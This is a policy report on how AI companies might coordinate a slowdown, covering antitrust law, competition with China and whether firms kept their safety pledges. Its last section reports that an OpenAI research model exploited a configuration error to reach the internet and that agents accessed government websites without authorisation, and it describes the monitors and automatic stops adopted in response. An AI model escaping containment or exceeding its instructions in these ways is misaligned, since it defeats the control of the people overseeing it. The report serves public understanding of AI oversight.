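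Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. If A cheats, B can go back to racing, so A gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. Let w be the weight a company gives each round relative to the one before. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the future losses add up to 2w ÷ (1 − w), which is more than the 1-point gain when w is above one third. The companies then need no outside penalty, as long as each can tell when the other cheats. But a company that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead may not care about later rounds.

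Reputation can also act as a penalty, if recruits and customers leave a company that breaks its word. The possibility of a shared catastrophe changes the payoffs too. If each company that races causes both companies an expected loss of D points, racing gains a company 1 point but loses it D points, so slowing is in its own interest when D is greater than 1. However, most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies, and a company may underestimate its own contribution to the risk.

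Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, similarly argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Felstead also argues that no company paused after the open letter of March 2023 because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### Why a pause might be illegal

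Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law from 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Price-fixing is one of these, and limiting output is usually another. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since rivals would be promising one another not to build or launch new models.

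A court might still apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), even though the case involved a limit on televised college football, because college sport cannot exist without some agreed rules. AI companies would struggle to make that argument, since they already build models without such rules.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider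 years of litigation and, if the company loses, treble damages (three times the harm).

The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. The risk is greatest if the companies sign a formal contract to pause. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

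This conflicts with what the two-company example requires. Inspection raises q and an agreed penalty supplies F, but both would help prove in court that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. Unilateral promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, are therefore safer under competition law, but they do nothing to stop a rival from racing.

### A lawsuit over public statements

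On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Six days later, four consumers sued the four companies in a federal court in California. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. It seeks treble damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

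The plaintiffs rely on public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, the policy chief at OpenAI, confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent.

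Amodei's essay gave no rate of progress and no start date, so the companies can reply that executives can endorse the same idea without agreeing on what any of them will do. Even if the case fails, it could discourage cooperation by giving companies a reason not to ask publicly whether a safety measure is legal.

### Safer kinds of cooperation

Cooperation is generally safer under antitrust law if it doesn't affect what companies build or when they release it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, includes safety testing and common standards among the kinds of AI collaboration that often help competition. For example, companies could agree on how to measure a model's hacking skills. If they also agreed not to release any model that scored above a certain level, the standard would become a limit on output.

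Companies can also exchange some information about risks fairly safely. For example, one company can warn another about a new way to get past safeguards without revealing its business plans. Exchanging training budgets and release dates would be more dangerous, because rivals could use them to coordinate commercially. Felstead (2025) lists information sharing among the possible antitrust concerns, along with market allocation, in which competitors divide up customers or fields of work.

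Companies have been cautious even with the safer kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust uncertainty may be holding back deeper collaboration. Since at least April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had discussed how to identify the copying but had avoided discussing how to counter it because of antitrust concerns.

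Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls antitrust law a central factor in limiting cooperation between AI companies, but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also contribute. If so, clearer law alone would not persuade companies to share what they know.

### Guidance, an exemption or a legal duty

The quickest remedy would be guidance from the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. In 2014 they stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. They could say the same about sharing information on AI risks, and explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But in late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and so far they have only asked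 for comments on a replacement.

A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Several of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favour such letters or other guidance, and almost none want Congress to write a special exemption. One argues that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change an outdated law. Another warns that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

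Guidance has two weaknesses. Review letters often take months, roughly as long as companies now take to replace a frontier model. And guidance does not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers in *Buist*, from suing.

A statutory exemption could protect companies from those suits. On 23 July 2026, a senator and a representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Just Security, the bill would let companies share information and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI to address six kinds of risk. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft by China and three other countries, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Self-improving AI is covered if it creates one of the other listed dangers.

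Under the bill, companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before any coordinated delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the listed risks. The department could also ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase those risks. Just Security's contributors consider abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards, though their organisation helped the sponsors with the bill.

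The bill would probably fit a speed limit on recursive self-improvement better than a general slowdown. Amodei also wants pacing to give the public more time to deliberate, which is not one of the six risks. The requirement that safety be a company's only purpose could also cause trouble, because plaintiffs would say a slowdown had another purpose if it also cut the company's costs or protected its lead.

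Any exemption faces political resistance. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. According to the *Buist* complaint, however, Congress had enacted none by September. The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since established companies benefit when everyone agrees to compete less. It applies more strongly to a broad exemption than to the July bill, which would require the companies to prove their purpose.

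The third remedy is for government to impose the limit. Felstead argues that a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The statute would also provide the penalty from the two-company example without any contract between rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

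Government encouragement alone does not exempt an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity just because officials had known of their price scheme and tacitly approved it. So if AI companies agreed to limit their pace of development at a White House meeting, the president's role as host would not by itself protect them from a lawsuit.

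An American exemption would not bind other countries either. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, with exceptions for some that benefit consumers.

### Companies outside the agreement

A company that stays outside an agreement can gain from everyone else's restraint, like the company in the example that races alone and gets 4. Among American companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the existing forum for cooperation, the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI and all the smaller developers do not.

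Members of a slowdown agreement would struggle to pressure a company that refused to join. They could agree not to sell it computing power, but a joint boycott of a competitor would create another antitrust problem. A law could cover the company without its consent, provided its models were above the legal threshold.

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and alter them. A developer can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but not to copies running elsewhere. Users can also cheaply retrain an open model to stop refusing such requests. If a company outside the agreement releases a dangerous model with open weights, the copies will remain in circulation even after a later promise to slow down.

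Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, and they reduce the American lead partly through distillation, or training on American models' outputs. Meserole testified, according to Just Security, that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation has helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. A Commerce Department analysis reported by Axios in May put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. By either estimate, American companies have little room to slow down alone.

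However, AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in America would also leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This answers the objection only to the extent that those companies' progress comes from copying.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year, making six months of normal progress. A Chinese company relying entirely on its own research would make twelve months of progress and draw level. If half its progress normally came from copying the American companies, that half would slow too, so it would make nine months of progress and finish three months behind. If all its progress came from copying, it would stay six months behind.

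The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. His claim is evidence of copying at the frontier, but it doesn't establish how much Chinese progress depends on copying. That share would probably fall as the American lead shrank, because a company that has nearly caught up has less to learn from its rival. Slower American development could therefore slow Chinese companies somewhat without China's cooperation, but the effect would weaken with each month.

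American companies could also make copying harder by giving only trusted partners access to new models at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But if several companies have comparable models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them, so the companies would have to restrict access together. A court might again treat that as a limit on output.

### Export controls and talks with China

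Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that export controls help protect it. Brookings attributes Chinese companies' shortage of computing power partly to these controls and partly to a lack of capital. In terms of the two-company example, the controls reduce what China could gain by racing while America slowed. They could also give China a reason to negotiate if it saw little chance of winning.

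Export controls could make an agreement less attractive to China. Amodei compares a limit on the speed of AI development to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each country's deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). START, the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, set the same ceilings for both sides. A common speed limit combined with export controls would tend to keep China behind, and its leaders might not accept staying behind permanently.

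The controls also have to work. In June Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested vast quantities of advanced American AI technology had got past them. Washington has also not settled how strict to be. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between using the controls as a bargaining chip with China and enforcing them firmly, and expects something in between. Amodei's plan requires firm enforcement during negotiations in which China would presumably ask for looser controls.

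Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". That is plausible if both sides slow down, but a country that slowed down alone could lose a lot, because this kind of progress might turn a small lead into a decisive one. Each country would therefore want proof of what the other's laboratories were doing, but embedded evaluators would be much harder to arrange between governments that fear espionage.

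American and Chinese officials have begun with more modest steps. In May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. Around the time of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and repeated use might build some trust, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

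Britain hopes to involve more countries. In November the UK Prime Minister's Office said it would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. The proposed compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

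## Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Companies and governments are more likely to accept a limit if they trust one another to keep to it. One way to judge how far to trust AI companies is to check whether they kept their earlier promises. Several outside groups have tried to score that record, mostly from public documents.

A scorer usually splits a promise into narrow yes-or-no questions. A promise to protect model weights, for example, might become a question about whether the company has a programme to detect thieves among its staff. The scorer looks for proof and awards a point for each yes. A missing point may mean that the company broke the promise, or that it kept the promise without telling anyone.

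A missing point is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise usually publish proof. Suppose 60 of 100 companies keep a promise. If 30 of them publish proof, the scorer awards 30 points, and 30 of the 70 companies without a point (43%) kept the promise. If 54 publish proof, only 6 of the 46 companies without a point (13%) kept it. The lack of any public sign of a bug bounty, which is a reward for outsiders who report faults, is therefore fairly good evidence of a broken promise, since a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Missing evidence about security is much weaker evidence, because a careful company may keep its defences secret.

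*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies at face value and warns that this may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments but does not follow through.

A company breaks a promise if the wording is clear, the time to act has come and the company does not act. If it changes the wording before then, it has revised the promise, not broken it. A revision may be just as disappointing, but it needs a different remedy, such as a rule that someone outside the company must approve changes. Some promises are so vague that nothing a company did could break them.

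### The White House pledge

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the pledge.

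The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple did worst, with 4 (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits their other numbers, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7% each, so the average across all sixteen cannot exceed 20.8%. The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report faults, with an average of 34.4% and eight companies at zero. The low score on rewards is probably more worrying, since companies have good reason to advertise them and little reason to describe their security.

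Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92.2% on helping people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, but those that made no such products received the points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other promise, so companies largely kept this one. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

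The scores don't show whether the pledge changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, although both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises suited the first group's existing practices better. If so, companies earned some of their points for what they would have done anyway.

A year after the pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Their own findings largely agree with hers.

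### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. That promise is much easier to check than one to protect model weights, because anyone can see whether a company has published its framework.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from at least ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, G42 and Naver as well as the best-known developers. No AI company had published such a policy before 2023, so this is one of the more substantial promises that companies kept.

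The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Meta and xAI are also on METR's list, but the two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a company had published a framework, while the Midas Project also judged whether the framework contained everything the company had promised. xAI, for instance, had published only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025.

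Two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai), had still not published the promised framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). This is among the clearest breaches on record, because the promise specified a document and a deadline. Reviewers for the index describe Z.ai as deferring entirely to government guidance. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", which may explain why the company has no framework.

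### Safety grades, and why scorers disagree

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. The evidence included news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies returned. The staff arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas and sent it to seven outside experts, who graded each company in the areas they knew best.

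No company scored above a C+. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for preparing to control AI at least as capable as people was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI shared. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, in which the experts graded eight companies. Four of those companies' grades have since fallen, and only Meta's has risen. OpenAI's fall is doubtful, however, because its score of 2.28 is 0.02 points short of a C+ and the Future of Life Institute prints the grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

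Four companies appear in both the index and the study of the White House pledge.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Safety index, June 2026 (highest possible score 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 |
| Google | 76.7% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 |

The results look so different mainly because the scorers measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had done what it promised. The index's experts judged whether its practices were good enough, whatever it had promised, so a company that kept all its modest promises could still get a D.

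The two assessments also used different evidence. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, though they acknowledged that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. One of the index's experts called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million against it. A scorer who reads only company documents will find the partnerships but not the verdict.

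Both methods have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues weight their 30 indicators equally, so a programme to catch insiders stealing a model counts as much as a list of the model's inappropriate uses. But they published every score with its source, and anyone can challenge them. The index's experts could weigh the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are secret. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the questions it grades. It organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the index's ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, did not return the survey this time, which may partly explain its fall. The experts also had other reasons, including large gaps in xAI's safety tests.

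### Promises rewritten before they came due

The harshest finding about the leading companies in the Future of Life Institute's index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

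In most of these cases, the companies revised their promises rather than broke them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their new texts, and Anthropic explained at length why it would no longer promise to pause alone. But a company that can rewrite a promise whenever it becomes burdensome has hardly limited itself. One of the index's experts called the pattern a "moving goalpost", and another thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined every company's framework. That seems right about Anthropic in particular, since the other companies modeled their policies on its own.

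Anthropic kept an important if-then promise in May 2025, though it had loosened the ASL-3 security standard earlier that month. It could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, so it applied its ASL-3 protections before releasing the model.

Revisions are fairest when the company announces them, because an unannounced edit can make it look as if the company never promised what it failed to do. Scorers who read only the current version of the policy will not notice the change. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study, is about measuring such edits.

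### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the work of the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. All six said the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Leike resigned and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Several of the six said the shortage grew worse after Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start.

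One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the last. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team would get 20,000 of them every year on the first reading, 5,000 on the second, and as few as 1,000 at the start on the third. On the third reading, OpenAI could turn down most requests until 2026 and still be on schedule, because the four years end in July 2027.

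The promised compute also probably shrank as a share of OpenAI's total, because the promise covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, not of what it acquired later. OpenAI's spending on compute has risen about threefold a year. If its supply of chips grew at the same rate, the promised 20% was less than 1% of the total three years later. OpenAI may well have used that much compute for safety research since it disbanded the team, but no one outside the company can know unless it publishes its accounts.

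OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on social media that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and that they would emphasize testing models in development over theoretical work about future ones. According to Kahn, their reply did not address the 20%.

OpenAI probably broke this promise. The six accounts are anonymous, but they agree on the main point, and Leike's public complaint supports them. The promise was worded loosely enough for OpenAI to argue that it could deliver most of the compute later, but it seems unlikely that a company planning to do so would disband the team meant to use it.

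Leaving employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company, so outsiders should not take silence from former staff as a sign that all is well. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit documents.

### Independent review before training

OpenAI's February 2023 statement on independent review before training gave no date beyond "at some point", so nobody can show that the company broke it. None of the 30 indicators for the White House pledge or the 37 in the index covers such review. The closest thing the scorers checked for was outside testing before release.

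OpenAI had also promised to say more later in 2023 about audits before release. It mentioned audits again that May, but as something an international authority might one day require of the most powerful systems, rather than something OpenAI would arrange for its own next model.

Companies followed their promises mostly with testing. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing and ranks it first for risk assessment. But the experts found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, in which outsiders would check the company's methods and results as well as test the model themselves. The experts also noted that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay some of their outside testers.

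OpenAI's survey answer shows how far the practice is from review before training. OpenAI said that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to answer the question about how outside testing fitted in with internal use. It deserves credit for that disclosure, and scorers should be careful not to penalize it for answering.

### A safety report with each release

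The companies that signed the White House pledge promised to publish reports on their significant new models, including safety test results, but they set no deadline.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without such a report. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. On 16 April, Google published a short model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results.

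The pledge has no exception for experimental releases, and Google opened the model to users of the free Gemini app within days. The delay therefore seems to go against the pledge's purpose, since a safety report helps people most before they rely on a model. It is harder to call the delay a breach, because the companies never said how soon a report had to appear. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the same model. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

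OpenAI had a better excuse that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and the pledge covers only models more powerful than those already available. That exception is weak because the company decides whether a model is powerful enough to need a report.

xAI had not signed the White House pledge, but it had committed in its own framework to share the results of its safety evaluations. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which the researchers behind *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* give as an example of a company failing to follow through. A model card appeared the next month. The researchers think that fines may help to bring practice into line with such commitments, and California's SB 53 now allows up to $1 million for each violation. A fine of that size would be a minor expense for these companies,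 so the publicity may matter more.

Regular reporting has otherwise become normal among the leading developers. OpenAI published nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 on people who had misused its models, including groups linked to governments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, as the White House pledge had required. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what. Its statement is therefore the only public evidence that they kept this promise.

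### Licensing and lobbying

In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to introduce federal licences and external audits for powerful AI. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Between the two hearings, OpenAI acted in a way that was closer to the second statement. In 2023 it lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required third-party evaluations and incident reports, saying the bill would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. In 2025 it supported a federal law that would override state laws on AI.

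OpenAI argues that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer, and that one national framework would be better. This is a reasonable objection to SB 1047 and is consistent with wanting federal licences, but it does not explain why Altman came to oppose government approval at the federal level too. OpenAI could also point out that in 2023 it wanted licences only above a high capability threshold. Since it never said what that threshold was, nobody can tell whether its models had crossed it by 2025.

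Altman's testimony was advice to legislators, not a promise, so OpenAI did not break a commitment when it changed its position. In 2026, it partly returned to its earlier position by endorsing SB 315, an Illinois frontier safety bill.

Other companies' records are also mixed. Anthropic first raised concerns about SB 1047, then cautiously supported it. In 2025, the company opposed federal efforts to override state laws. It also endorsed California's SB 53 and the Illinois bill. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 directly. Trade groups that represent them opposed several other bills, but this is weaker evidence of either company's views because members may not share all of a group's positions. xAI has taken no public position on most of these bills, though Elon Musk supported SB 1047.

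Political spending is even harder to attribute. Brockman co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that had raised more than $125 million by 2026 and opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety tests before release. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any such group, so the money is better evidence of Brockman's views than of OpenAI's official policy. But he was also one of three people who wrote OpenAI's 2023 call for an international authority.

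## What have companies done since calling for a slowdown?

Companies have mostly carried out the testing and reporting they promised, but slowing down is a bigger sacrifice. Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted training and held back models, but both also released their strongest models yet. Both had publicly accepted the idea of pacing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures on the summer's staff letter and reports that both companies endorsed it.

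### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first acted after the attack on Hugging Face in July, when it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then gradually let this work resume under tighter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, search them for weaknesses and extend the monitoring. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and gave no date for starting it.

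On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes a model at that level as able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

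In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level, not just slow it, until it had written safeguards for that level. By 18 August, some Astra training and testing met the new security rules and could go ahead, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. Safety and alignment work was to resume first. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning.

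OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because in early August it had only failed to rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed this, it had new safeguards. An outsider would need internal logs to check whether those safeguards were in place before the training they were supposed to cover. OpenAI also wrote the safeguards itself and decided when they were good enough. But the threshold changed what the company did before the model reached customers, and few voluntary commitments have had such a visible effect.

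In the August post, OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total, but it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. With a fixed number of chips, the company could therefore run these models about a sixth less. The overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does, but OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year, fast enough to make up the difference in about two months.

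### The September halt

The August improvements did not prevent another breach in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second pause in three months.

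OpenAI had listed better isolation from the internet among its August improvements. The September breach suggests OpenAI had resumed some work before the new controls covered everything, or that the controls had faults.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself decided when it had met that condition, and it resumed training after eleven days. It announced the restart on 23 October, and Reuters reported it the same day. Counting to that date would wrongly put the length of the halt at 33 days.

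OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and continually tests the containment with its strongest models. The company also requires a review before staff can use a new model and another before release. If a model reaches the internet, monitoring software automatically stops the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

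The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic system gives the order to stop. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. A fast switch does little to shorten that hour, but the automatic stop removes the delay for one important kind of breach, so it may matter more than the 35-second limit. These controls probably matter more than the eleven days because they also apply to later training runs.

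During the halt, OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when something fails, but the same persistence may lead it to look for a way around a security barrier. OpenAI has since released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 missed its planned release, but without a published standard they cannot tell how far it fell short or what changed in the next version.

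### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic says this delay, its main one, did not follow an incident. Some news reports confused it with a delay in releasing a finished model. For example, Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model to gain six weeks. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain, while the pauses in release and internal use apply to models it already has.

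Smaller research projects continue during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects this work to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland gives a less favourable estimate, that the delay will set dangerous capabilities back by two to three days. Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition is much like OpenAI's in September and depends on the company's own judgement.

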